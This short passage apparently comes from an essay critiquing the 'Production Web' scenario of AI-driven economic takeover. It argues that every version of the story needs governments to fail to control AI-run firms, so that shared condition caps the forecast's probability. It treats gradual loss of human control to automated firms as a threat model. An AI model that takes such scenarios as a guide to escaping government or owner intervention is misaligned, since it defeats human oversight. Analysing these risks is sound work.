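However, this defense works only for the parts of the stories that differ. Every version of the Production Web requires governments to fail to control the firms. If that has a 30% chance, adding more versions cannot raise the chance of the ending above 30%. The forecast therefore depends much less on whether AI replaces managers or engineers first than on whether governments and owners can still intervene.
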